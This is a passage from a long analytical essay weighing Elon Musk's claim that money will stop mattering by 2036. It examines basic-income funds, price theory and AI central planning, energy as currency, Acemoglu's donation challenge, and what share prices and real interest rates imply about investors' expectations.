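Altman has moved in this direction. While his basic-income trial was still running, he proposed in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, that large companies should give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. A similar tax on private land would add cash. He estimated that the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a portion of an AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate.

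At SpaceX's July value of $1.6 trillion, the 2.5% levy would yield shares worth $40 billion a year, or about $120 per American resident. After ten years the public would own around 22% of the company. Even one of the world's largest companies would pay for very little of a high income, so the fund would need shares in most of the economy.

People who own shares also risk losing money if prices fall, and those who need cash may sell. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up owning much of the country's industry. A fund like Alaska's prevents such sales by keeping the investments and paying out only a dividend. Giving people computing power instead of shares or a dividend would work poorly, since anyone who needed rent money would sell it at once for whatever they could get.

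### Who gains now

Workers' share of American income is already at a record low. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The share was about 58% in 1970. Most of the decline happened before companies had AI useful enough to replace workers, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect. But each further one-point drop now shifts roughly $320 billion a year from employees to others, mainly the owners of capital.

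Few people own much of that capital. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households owned nearly nine-tenths of shares in 2025, including those held through funds, while the poorest half owned about 1%. If profits replaced wages tomorrow, most families would receive almost nothing without a new tax, a cheque or a public fund.

### Why would the owners agree to share?

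Beddoes pressed Musk harder on politics than on economics. She could not see how an angry and frightened public would get from the present to his future, and warned that voters might elect a far-left government that raised taxes until the economy crumbled. Musk replied that he was no Candide, Voltaire's relentless optimist, and accepted that there were risks. Asked what governments should do, he returned to his proposal that AI companies check each other's models for dangers, which might make the models safer but would not provide an income for people without wages.

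The opposite danger is that voters ask for a share and don't get it. Marinescu worries that once it is clear who the winners are, they will ask why they have to pay for other people's problems. Today workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. If machines did nearly all the work, people would lose both kinds of leverage and have to rely on their votes.

As output grew, the same cheques would at least take a smaller share of it. An owner might well prefer giving up 5% of output to facing nationalisation or riots. The years before output had grown that much would be more dangerous. If it had only doubled, the cheques would take more than a quarter of it, and people might already have lost their jobs.

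History is somewhat encouraging, since earlier economic upheavals led to the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax, as Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*. He adds that governments sometimes acted late. They also had decades to respond, partly because employers still needed workers and most people could support themselves in the meantime.

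Senator Bernie Sanders raised the same problem in December 2025, after Musk wrote on X that there would be no poverty and no need to save. In a video, Sanders asked how a young nurse who lost her job would feed her family. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he also criticised Musk for spending more than $270 million to help elect President Trump, who then cut health and food programmes. Musk has since proposed that the Treasury send people cheques, but he hasn't said how much someone like the nurse would get or when.

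Trump's record is more mixed than Sanders suggests. In 2020 he signed two laws that sent most Americans cheques, and a third round followed under President Biden. Congress can therefore agree on cash payments in an emergency, even under a Republican president. But the three rounds were temporary and came to at most $3,200 per adult.

Jason Stockwood had a more modest aim than Musk. As Britain's investment minister, he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that some sort of basic income, along with retraining, might be needed to "soft-land" industries that AI makes obsolete. Rogelberg notes that Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it, because he feared AI would make a very small elite even wealthier.

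Britain would find this harder than the United States, since most of the leading AI companies are American. In Bastani and colleagues' model, foreign ownership of the new machines puts pressure on government budgets even if public services don't expand, because much of the income leaves the country. A government can still tax foreign companies' sales to its residents. Britain already charges 2% on the local revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, and could extend the tax to AI services. However, Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies in this way.

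## Money: would it stop mattering in 2036?

Money will almost certainly still matter in 2036, and probably for as long as people want things robots can't make more of. If Musk's abundance arrived and everyone shared in it, people might stop worrying about the cost of food or transport. They would still need money, or something that does the same job, to decide who gets a flat in central London. Robot owners would also need prices, or a very good substitute, to choose what to make.

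### Musk's argument

Musk's argument for the end of money has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People want money only for the goods and services it buys.
2. By 2036, robots and AI will provide more goods and services than anyone could consume.
3. So nobody will need money.

The conclusion follows only if people can also get the goods without paying for them, which Musk took for granted.

"Money won't matter" could describe three different futures. Money might disappear, along with prices and bank balances. People might keep money but not need it for ordinary goods. Or they might still pay for things as they do now, but be so well off that an extra thousand dollars would make little difference to them.

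Musk told Kamath on People by WTF that money "disappears as a concept", though he added that he wasn't sure. His comments in The Economist's interview fit better with people not needing money for ordinary goods. His examples were food, housing, transport and entertainment, and he expected taxation to become only "somewhat irrelevant". But he also promised people anything they could think of, which goes well beyond ordinary goods.

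The easiest version of the prediction to defend is that money will matter less to people's well-being. Surveys generally find that people with higher incomes report being happier, but that each extra dollar adds less. If output grew several times over and most people shared in the gains, an extra dollar would matter less to them. This is a much more modest prediction than Musk's, since it is already true of rich people.

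### What else money buys

Musk's account of his wealth contradicts his claim that people want money only for goods and services. He told Beddoes that his fortune gives him little more than temporary control over the direction of his companies. In *The billionaire who did away with money*, the Marxist economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) call this the most important sentence in the interview. They argue that money matters because it gives its owner command over what companies build, which risks they take and which technologies they speed up.

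Musk added that controlling companies won't matter once AI is smart enough to be in charge. He may be right, but money would then lose its use as a way to control companies because people had lost control of the economy, whether or not goods were abundant.

Money also buys status. Kamath asked what people would compete for if everybody had a high income, and suggested that "enough is not enough". Musk said he wasn't exactly sure, because nobody can see past the singularity, but he argued that human wants have a limit. He said people can eat only so much, and once AI had provided everything they could think of, it would have to find other things to do. This is convincing about food but not about status, which depends on comparison, since half of people would still have less than the median if everyone became eleven times richer.

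### What robots can't multiply

Some things have already become so cheap that people rarely think about paying for them. A column in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, recalls families who watched the clock during long-distance calls, and Indians in the Gulf who spent precious earnings on calling home. An internet call now costs almost nothing extra, and photographs, music and maps have also become nearly free. The column defends Musk with the old economic idea that "abundance can destroy price".

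These examples are all information, which a computer can copy for almost nothing. A meal uses up ingredients, so its price can fall a long way without reaching zero. Cheap recordings didn't make live music cheap. The average ticket for a big concert tour cost about five times as much in 2024 as in 1996, while American consumer prices doubled.

Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, objected to Musk's prediction mainly on the grounds that scarcity would last. In *Musk, Marx and a future without money*, published by the university's business school, he called the prediction "an idea worth taking seriously", though he found the ten-year timetable much easier to question. He described money as largely a response to scarcity. An economy can produce only so much in a year, and people use money and markets to divide it up. If technology greatly reduced scarcity, they would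 no longer need money to limit how much each person consumes.

But Andersson doesn't expect all scarcity to disappear. Robots might build millions of homes, but they couldn't create unlimited land in central Stockholm, London or New York. AI might make many services almost free, but people would still have limited time and attention. AI and robots also need energy and minerals, which are finite. He cited a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres will more than double their electricity use by 2030. He concluded that as long as there isn't enough of something for everyone who wants it, somebody has to decide who gets it.

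Andersson gave more reasons for doubt in the Swedish version of his assessment, *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), which came out in October. AI and robots won't have the same effect everywhere in the world, and law and politics move more slowly than technology. Pollution, climate change or natural disasters could create new shortages. And not everyone who wants a beach plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine can have one. Andersson agreed with Musk about the direction of change, though. Even if money survives, he thinks it reasonable to expect something like a citizen's income or shorter working hours.

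The beach plot and the Van Gogh are positional goods, meaning their supply is fixed or people value them because others don't have them. Suppose 10,000 families each want one of 1,000 beach plots. If every family becomes eleven times richer, they can all bid eleven times as much, but 9,000 of them still won't get a plot. A government could hold a lottery instead, but some winners would prefer a cabin in the mountains, and some losers would offer them a good deal for the plot. Unless the government banned such trades, people would soon want something like money to make them easier.

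Robots might make coastline less scarce by building more of it, and an AI might paint a copy of a Van Gogh that no visitor could tell from the original. The copy would satisfy people who want to look at the painting but not those who want to own the original. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless*, a response to an earlier version of Musk's claim, points out that people tend to spend more on services and less on goods as they get richer. It predicts that money will still ration things like desirable neighbourhoods and exclusive schools. People might no longer pay for these mainly from wages, but they would still need money from another source.

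Andersson's argument holds however good AI becomes, but it doesn't establish how much money would matter. If robots made everything free except beach plots and old master paintings, most people could ignore money most of the time. City land is a more serious problem for Musk's prediction, because everyone needs somewhere to live and many people want to live in the same places.

### Plenty of goods, but for whom?

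Producing enough for everyone doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a share. The world produces nearly 3,000 calories of food per person per day, which is more than enough, yet the United Nations estimated that around 670 million people went hungry in 2024. Bellofiore and Vertova use the examples of food, homes and medicines to argue that Musk confuses the ability to produce something with the right to have it.

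War and the cost of moving food cause part of that hunger, and cheap robots could at least make food cheaper to move. But a company that owns robots has little reason to give away what they make if people will pay for it. Competition could push prices down towards the cost of production, as it has for phone calls, but if one or two companies owned most of the robots, they could keep prices well above that cost.

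Ownership is also the main difference between Musk and Karl Marx, whom Andersson compares. Marx also expected markets and money to lose their function eventually, but he wanted people to own the means of production collectively and to produce according to society's needs. Musk expects entrepreneurs and private capital to create so much that money and markets gradually lose some of their purpose. Andersson thinks their real common ground is recognising that a huge rise in productive capacity reopens the question of who gets the output. He thinks politics and institutions have to settle that question, and that technology can't.

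Marx also imagined the change in two stages. In 1875 he described an early form of communism in which workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked and exchange them for goods from a common store. People would take what they needed only later, once output was plentiful. Musk's cheques would similarly come before the end of money.

Arab News' *The dangerous illusion of Elon Musk’s cashless AI Utopia* (2026) compares Musk's vision with the Bolsheviks' ideal of a society without money and warns that it could end in something like Soviet ration cards. During the civil war after the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks paid many workers in rations, and some Bolsheviks welcomed the collapse of the rouble as the end of money. By 1924 they had introduced a new, stable currency. Russia was desperately poor, so its experience is weak evidence about an economy of plenty.

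### How would producers know what to make?

Producers use prices to decide what to make and how to make it. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state without market prices for machines, land and materials couldn't make these decisions sensibly. In his essay, included in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader*, he accepts that a planner can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but argues that the hard part is finding the cheapest way to produce them.

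Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make it cheaper to transport some goods but would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. A planner can't subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work, but a company can convert both into money and work out whether the line is worth building.

Suppose a smelter and a desalination plant want the same power supply. The smelter would use it to make aluminium for robots, and the desalination plant to turn seawater into drinking water. The figures are made up for illustration.

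| For each megawatt-hour of electricity | Aluminium smelter | Desalination plant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 67 kg of aluminium | 250 cubic metres of water |
| Value of the output | $200 | $250 |
| Costs other than electricity | $140 | $150 |
| Most it can pay for the electricity | $60 | $100 |

The desalination plant gets the power because it can outbid the smelter. If heavy rain then fills the reservoirs and the price of water drops by a fifth, the plant can pay only $50 per megawatt-hour, and the smelter gets the power. Without prices, a planner would know only that a megawatt-hour can produce either 67 kg of metal or 250 cubic metres of water.

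In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody can have all the information needed to find the best use of resources, because it is scattered among people who each know about their own place and time. He accepted that for someone who had it all, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society* explains his example of tin. When something disrupts the supply, users need to know only that tin costs more, and they use less of it or look for substitutes.

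Prices are an imperfect guide to how resources should be used. People with swimming pools can outbid poorer people who need drinking water, and Mises himself pointed out that the accounts of a waterworks leave out the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil. Even with abundance, people would still need some guide. Robots could lower the costs of both projects, but the projects would still compete for electricity unless there was enough for every use people wanted.

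### Could an AI do it without markets?

A superhuman AI might be able to work out the best use of the electricity by itself. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the debate that Hayek's article began. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains how with a model of a head office and its local managers. AI helps the head office by turning knowledge that existed only in the managers' heads into data, and by processing far more data at once than people can.

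If the managers are all alike, central control is sure to be more efficient in their model when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

N is the number of managers, and K is how many of their businesses the head office can keep track of. λ is how many times as productive a manager's effort is when the head office coordinates the businesses. α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve without the head office. With 100 shops and α at 0.2, coordination must make effort about 2.4 times as productive if the head office can keep track of 50 shops, but only 1.2 times if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

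Large firms were moving in this direction long before today's AI. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to instruct its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office decides what each of its stores will stock.

But these companies plan using market prices. Walmart knows what its suppliers charge and what its customers will pay. Mises made a similar point about the publicly owned businesses of his day, which could do their accounts because they operated in a market economy. An AI that ran the whole economy would have no outside prices to use.

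An AI could calculate its own prices. When a computer works out how to get the most from limited resources, it can also work out how much one more unit of each would be worth. Economists call these values shadow prices, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed an early version of the method in 1939. An AI could use them to decide whether electricity should go to a desalination plant or an aluminium smelter, without anybody paying for it. It would still have to compare water and aluminium in a common unit, so money would survive as a unit of account even if nobody had any to spend.

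The AI would also need to know how much people wanted the water. Asking them wouldn't work well, because people can claim to want everything badly if they don't have to give anything up. The AI could instead give everyone a limited number of points, but points people can spend on whatever they like are close to money. Or it could predict what people want from their behaviour. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, but they expect decisions that are better made locally to become a smaller part of the economy.

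Others think Hayek's objection still stands. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that he was concerned with different kinds of knowledge, not just with how fast a planner could collect it. Zou's *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* accepts that AI strengthens the case for some forms of planning but also concludes that the objection stands.

AI planning is still the most plausible route to an economy without money, but it would require companies and governments to put nearly all production under common control, which Musk hasn't proposed. As long as robots, mines and power stations have different owners, those owners will need some way to pay each other, even if consumers get everything free.

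### Energy instead of dollars

Musk described money to Kamath as a "database for labor allocation", meaning a record of how much of other people's work each person can call on. Somebody stranded on a desert island with a trillion dollars would have nobody to pay. On this view, money loses its purpose once machines do all the work. But the example works because the island has no other people. If somebody else lived there and owned the only spring, money could be useful even if neither of them worked.

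He expects energy to replace money. According to IT之家's *马斯克预言到2036年金钱将不再重要* (2026), he told Tesla's shareholders in 2025 that conventional money might one day not exist and that people might measure value in watts. Later that year he told Kamath that energy was "the true currency", because nobody can create it by passing a law. In June 2026 he wrote on X that "mass and energy will take the place of dollars", as reported in Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026). He gave no date, but expected the change to happen long before AI used a millionth of the Sun's power.

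If people paid for things with energy, they would still have money under another name. A shop could charge 500 kilowatt-hours for a coat, and the customer could transfer a claim on that much electricity. This would resemble the gold standard, with energy in place of gold. If people also paid with mass, they would need an exchange rate, which is a price, such as the number of kilowatt-hours that a kilogram of lithium is worth.

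Valuing things by the energy needed to make them would be a bigger change, but it would work badly. The 67 kg of aluminium and the 250 cubic metres of water each take a megawatt-hour of electricity, so they would have the same value even in a drought. The beach plot took no energy to make, so it would cost nothing even though 10,000 families want it.

In the 1930s the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the North American economy, proposed giving everyone an equal number of energy certificates. People couldn't have saved the certificates or given them to anyone else, so they would have been closer to rations than to money. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman was active in the movement's Canadian branch.

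Energy would also be an awkward currency. A kilowatt-hour is worth little in a sunny desert at noon and much more in a cold city on a winter evening. Kamath objected that if solar satellites made energy free and abundant, it couldn't be a store of wealth. Musk replied that nobody can really store wealth, only accumulate numbers that influence what other people do. Energy money would also undermine his plan for the cheques, because the Treasury can't create kilowatt-hours by changing a database.

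### The Culture novels

Musk told both Kamath and Beddoes that the best picture of the future he expects is in the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The people of the Culture live without money, wages or private property in the usual sense. Minds, which are AIs far more intelligent than humans, run the ships and habitats and make sure people have what they need. The Culture therefore depends on AI planning as well as abundance. Banks argued in a 1994 essay about the books that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market economy.

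Banks called himself a socialist, as Fortune (2026) notes, but when Beddoes mentioned this, Musk said he wasn't sure he entirely agreed. Bellofiore and Vertova complain that Musk takes the Minds from the novels and leaves out the society. Nobody in the Culture controls the machines by owning shares in them, whereas Musk told Beddoes he needs voting control of SpaceX to plan five to ten years ahead. Beddoes also didn't find the Culture very appealing, because its humans have so little power compared with the Minds.

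Banks could make the Minds benevolent by writing them that way, so the novels are not evidence that such a society would work. He also gave the Culture enough room to build new habitats, which removes most of the problem of scarce land. But concert tickets are still a positional good in *Look to Windward* (2000), where too many people want to hear a famous composer's new work in person, and they trade favours for tickets until they have almost reinvented money.

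### Do the predictions fit together?

Musk's predictions about government cheques, taxes and falling prices all require money that still matters. They are consistent with his prediction that money will stop mattering in 2036 only if they describe the years before then.

Money might stop mattering if prices eventually fell so far that goods weren't worth charging for. In the earlier example, output grows elevenfold by 2036 and the money supply fivefold. A household that now earns $100,000 and spends $60,000 of it on food, housing and transport would earn $500,000 in 2036 if its income kept up with the average. The same purchases would cost about $27,000, or 5.5% of its income. Americans now spend about that share of their income on groceries, and they still notice grocery prices.

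Even if output kept growing elevenfold every decade, those purchases wouldn't fall to a hundredth of their present share of income until about 2045. That also assumes housing gets cheaper as fast as everything else, which scarce city land could prevent. A household whose cheque bought only what $50,000 buys today would still have to budget much as a household on $50,000 does now.

A fixed date would also work against deflation by giving people a strong reason to spend early. People accept dollars because they expect others to accept them later. If everyone knew that dollars would be useless from January 2036, anybody selling something scarce would refuse them in December 2035. Sellers who foresaw this would be reluctant to take dollars in November, and so on back towards the present. People would hurry to exchange their dollars for land and other lasting assets.

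Taxes would slow the rush because Americans have to pay them in dollars. Doubt about the date would slow it too, and there is plenty of doubt now, since investors are still paying for profits that companies won't earn until after 2036. But if more people came to believe Musk's date, the deflation he predicts would become less likely.

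## Acemoglu's pledge and what asset prices imply

Investors don't appear to believe money will stop mattering in 2036. If they did, they would probably pay much less for SpaceX's shares. They would also want far more than the present 3% interest, after inflation, to lend for ten years. Musk has said he will do something like giving away his fortune by 2036, but so far he has promised only a small part of it.

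### The pledge

On 27 July 2026, four days after The Economist released the interview, Daron Acemoglu posted a clip of it on X. Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect on productivity are among the lowest, suggested in the post that Musk pledge to give his wealth of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036. An impartial body would approve the charities as effective and non-ideological, according to Lake (2026) in *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune*. Acemoglu argued that the pledge would make Musk's belief in AI credible and reassure people who worry about the power of billionaires.

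Musk responded, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" He did not explain what he meant.

Lake reports this as a reply to Acemoglu, and Colliander (2026), in *Nobelpristagare till Musk*, repeated her account for Swedish readers. But Benzinga's *Elon Musk to Donate His Wealth Before 2036?* (2026) reports that Musk was replying to the author Gad Saad, who had quoted Acemoglu's post. Benzinga is probably right, because its account is more specific and it is easy to mistake a reply to Saad's post for a reply to the post he quoted. If so, "these lines" might also refer to something Saad added.

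The $1 trillion figure was out of date because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply since June. Benzinga gives Bloomberg's estimate of $709 billion at the time of the exchange. Gizmodo's *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* cites $715 billion from Forbes.

Musk's record gave little reason to expect a large gift. His foundation gave away about $474 million in 2024, including about $370 million to a Texas non-profit that runs a school near several of his companies. In 2021 the head of the United Nations' food programme asked him for $6.6 billion to feed hungry people. Musk declined and gave money to his own foundation instead, according to Gizmodo. He has made some outside gifts. In late 2025 he gave about 210,000 Tesla shares, worth nearly $100 million, to unnamed charities, according to *诺奖得主挑战马斯克* (孙, 2026).

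### What Musk has promised since

Musk does not appear to have made the pledge. On 19 October he promised every American child one SpaceX share. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, valued the gift at about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings.

On 25 November Musk doubled the offer to two shares. Half of the gift comes from his own holdings, and SpaceX will issue the other half as new shares, as Lin (2026) explains in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*. The headline of Berkowitz (2026), *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, credits the whole gift to Musk. The new shares dilute every existing shareholder by about 0.5%, including Musk, who owns roughly 45% of the company. His half of the gift would be worth about $9 billion, and the dilution would cost him about $4 billion more.

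The shares will go into Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025. SpaceX is due to transfer its half in December. Musk will add his in June 2027, when he is first allowed to transfer them. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the child is nearly an adult, whichever comes first.

Musk has also said he will give every child another share each year. If he gave 70 million shares a year from 2027 to 2036, he would give away about 11% of his SpaceX holdings. Acemoglu asked him to give everything to charities.

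It isn't clear whether Musk meant the gift as his answer to Acemoglu. It is closer to Beddoes's suggestion of giving people shares in his companies, possibly through Trump Accounts. Musk has also changed his mind about such gifts. In December 2025, he called Michael and Susan Dell's $6.25 billion donation to the same accounts a "nice gesture" but unnecessary, because nobody would need to save. He now describes shares as "stakes in the future economy", which suggests that he expects ownership to keep mattering.

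### What a pledge would show

Acemoglu's proposal works like a bet that Musk pays only if he is wrong. Musk could wait until the last day of 2036 to give away his fortune. If money no longer mattered by then, the donation would make no difference to him or the charities, but if it still mattered, they would receive one of the largest fortunes in history.

By Musk's own forecasts, a handover at the end of 2036 would not reduce his power or his access to goods. He would lose control of his companies, which he told The Economist is about all his fortune gives him, but he thinks AI will probably be in charge by then.

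Even so, a pledge would be weak evidence of what Musk believes, because nobody could easily enforce it. In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. A legally binding transfer with a fixed date would be more convincing.

### Why is the fortune worth anything today?

Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, pointed out a problem with Acemoglu's proposal. If money doesn't matter in 2036, Musk may not have a trillion dollars to give away. In that case, she asked, "why is it worth a trillion today?"

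Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when share prices fall), had made a similar point in December 2025. When Musk wrote that nobody would need to save, Chanos replied that there would be no need for high share prices either, "or any equity market whatsoever", quoted in Benzinga's *Famed Short Seller Jim Chanos Slams Elon Musk's 'No Need To Save'* (2025).

Their argument relies on the standard way of valuing a share. A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out, now or later. Later payments are worth less today, because investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If investors require a return of r a year, the price should be

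P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where D₁ is the payment expected in one year, D₂ the payment in two years, and so on. With a required return of 8%, a payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $46 now.

Suppose a share will pay $3 next year and the payments then grow by 5% a year for ever. If investors require an 8% return, the share is worth 3 / (0.08 − 0.05) = $100. The first ten payments account for about $25 of that. If everyone knew that payments after 2036 would be worthless, the share would immediately lose about three-quarters of its value.

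Selling before 2036 wouldn't avoid the loss. A buyer in 2033 would pay only for the three years of payments left, and a buyer in 2030 would offer less because of that.

SpaceX would probably suffer more than this imaginary company, because its investors are paying mainly for profits it hasn't made yet. At the closing price on 25 November, it was worth about $1.7 trillion. To justify that value with payments from 2027 to 2036 alone, it would have to pay out nearly $260 billion every year, more than twice the roughly $112 billion Apple earned in its 2025 financial year. Musk also prefers long-term investments, even at the expense of short-term earnings, which would push much of the profit close to 2036 or beyond.

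Still, the price doesn't prove that investors give Musk's forecast no chance. If they thought it 10% likely, the $100 share would be worth about $92. A robot boom could also bring SpaceX enormous profits in the early 2030s, while people still needed money. And shareholders might one day receive something scarce instead of dollars, such as computing power or land, but they could trade it for other scarce things, which would bring back much of what money does.

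### Shares as a way to control companies

The best reply to Gopinath and Chanos is that shares also carry votes. Musk has said for some time that he cares more about the votes than the wealth. In May 2025 he told the Qatar Economic Forum that his wish for a larger stake in Tesla was "not a money thing" but a matter of reasonable control (Fortune, 2025).

This explains why Musk might keep his shares even if he expected their payments to become worthless, but not why anybody else would pay $127 for one. Musk holds most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. They are buying a claim on future profits, and their trades set the price that makes Musk's stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

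So the high price is better evidence of what those investors believe than of what Musk believes. He can consistently believe that money will stop mattering while others bid up his shares because they disagree. It is harder for him to hold that belief and also present SpaceX as a good long-term investment. He told Beddoes that spending on the Moon and Mars would ultimately bring a very high return, but a financial return is useful only if money still matters when it arrives.

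### The interest-rate test

Share prices are a poor test of the abundance forecast because faster growth raises companies' profits, which pushes prices up, but can also raise the return investors require, which pushes prices down. If the required return in the earlier example rose from 8% to 28% and the company's payments still grew by 5% a year, the $100 share would fall to $13.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow against their future income. If most people expect this, fewer will lend and more will borrow, which raises real interest rates.

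Musk's elevenfold example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a dollar is worth one-eleventh as much to people once they are eleven times richer, an assumption economists call log utility. Somebody who lends a dollar for ten years would then want at least $11 back, adjusted for inflation, which is a real return of 27% a year. People also tend to prefer having things sooner, and if that impatience adds 1% a year, the rate is about 28%.

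The general rule is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year, and log utility means that it equals 1. Chow and colleagues say economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, Musk's growth rate implies a real interest rate of 14.5%.

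The American government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With log utility and 1% impatience, that corresponds to growth of about 1.9% a year.

Yields have gone up recently. In September, the Treasury auctioned such bonds at a yield of 2.653%, the highest since 2008, according to 杨's *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November. Spending on AI may have contributed, but so may large budget deficits and the Federal Reserve's September rate increase. The yield is still only about a tenth of what the elevenfold example implies.

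Bond prices also count against Musk's prediction of deflation. Ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds yield about 5.1%, around 2.2 points more than inflation-protected ones. That gap roughly measures the annual inflation investors expect. If they expected prices to fall by 7.6% a year, as in the earlier example, an ordinary bond would offer a real return of nearly 14%, and they would rush to buy it.

### How much can interest rates tell us?

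The test is much better at ruling out a high probability of Musk's forecast than a small one. The table assumes log utility, 1% impatience, and consumption that either grows elevenfold in ten years or grows by 2% a year.

| Chance that investors give to elevenfold growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 100% | 28% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only about one percentage point to yields, because savers worry most about the future in which they stay relatively poor and will need the money. Investors might therefore take the possibility of explosive growth seriously without moving yields much.

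Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with growth forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that the two tend to rise together. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth. But these countries were growing by a few percent a year, so we can't tell from the data whether this link holds at 27% growth.

Investors could be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument when long-term real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, and bond investors may have done so too. Investors who spot such a mistake can usually profit by trading on it, which helps to correct the price. Here they would have less incentive to trade, because much of the profit might arrive when they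 were already rich.

A more serious objection is that AI could make people save more, because workers who fear losing their wages may want something to fall back on. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his summary, in which he advises caution in using bond yields to judge what investors expect from AI.

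Some market evidence supports this. PIMCO, a large bond manager, found that long-term yields tended to fall around the release of new AI models, whereas the simple test predicts a rise. PIMCO suggests that AI may increase demand for safe assets, but it sells bond funds and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

This objection is a better defence of the rapid growth forecast than of Musk's whole prediction. In the future he predicts, everyone receives a high income, so people have no reason to fear losing their wages. If investors expected both the boom and the high income for everyone, they would have less reason to save as a precaution, and real rates should rise much as the simple rule predicts. Low yields are easier to reconcile with an AI boom in which many people expect to be left out.

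People might also save more if they expect better things to buy, an objection by Nicholas Decker that Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discusses. Someone expecting a treatment in 2035 that adds 20 healthy years of life would want money to pay for it. And if people care only about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. Both possibilities weaken the test, but in both, people still want money in 2036.

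### Should anyone stop saving for retirement?

If most people believed Musk, they would save less, which is the behaviour the interest-rate test is meant to detect. On a podcast in January 2026, he advised people not to worry about saving for retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also said on the podcast that he expected AI to provide better medical care within five years than anyone can get today, even for people without savings, and to remove any limit on the supply of goods and services.

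Many Americans already have little saved. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had an emergency fund covering three months of expenses. Fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings.

Suppose a 45-year-old who earns $60,000 could save $6,000 a year until retiring in 2046. If the savings earned 2.9% a year after inflation, about what inflation-protected bonds now pay, they would grow to around $160,000 in today's money, enough to provide about $10,600 a year for 20 years. The example ignores tax and assumes a public pension of $25,000 a year, roughly the present American average.

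| | Money stops mattering in 2036 | Money still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Saves $6,000 a year | Has given up $60,000 of spending by 2036 | Has about $35,600 a year in retirement |
| Doesn't save | Has spent the $60,000 | Has $25,000 a year in retirement |

If Musk is right, the saver has lived on a tenth less for ten years and can then have almost anything, whereas someone who followed his advice would have 30% less to live on for 20 years if he is wrong. Waiting until 2036 to find out would also be expensive, because somebody who started saving then, at 55, would have to put aside about $14,000 a year, or 23% of their pay, to end up with as much as the saver.

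Under the interest-rate test's assumptions about impatience and the value of money, saving is the better choice unless Musk's forecast is more than about 77% likely to come true. Few forecasters would put the chance close to that. The exact figure depends on the example, and a person with a generous pension or expensive debts might reasonably save less.

The table also leaves out the case where savings would matter most, in which machines take the jobs and the government sends small cheques or none. Maresca (2025), an earlier paper, found that households that expect AI to automate work have an extra reason to build up wealth, because the income from AI goes to people who already own some. Someone who agrees with Musk that machines will take the jobs, but doubts that the government will send large cheques, should therefore save more and perhaps put some of the savings into shares.

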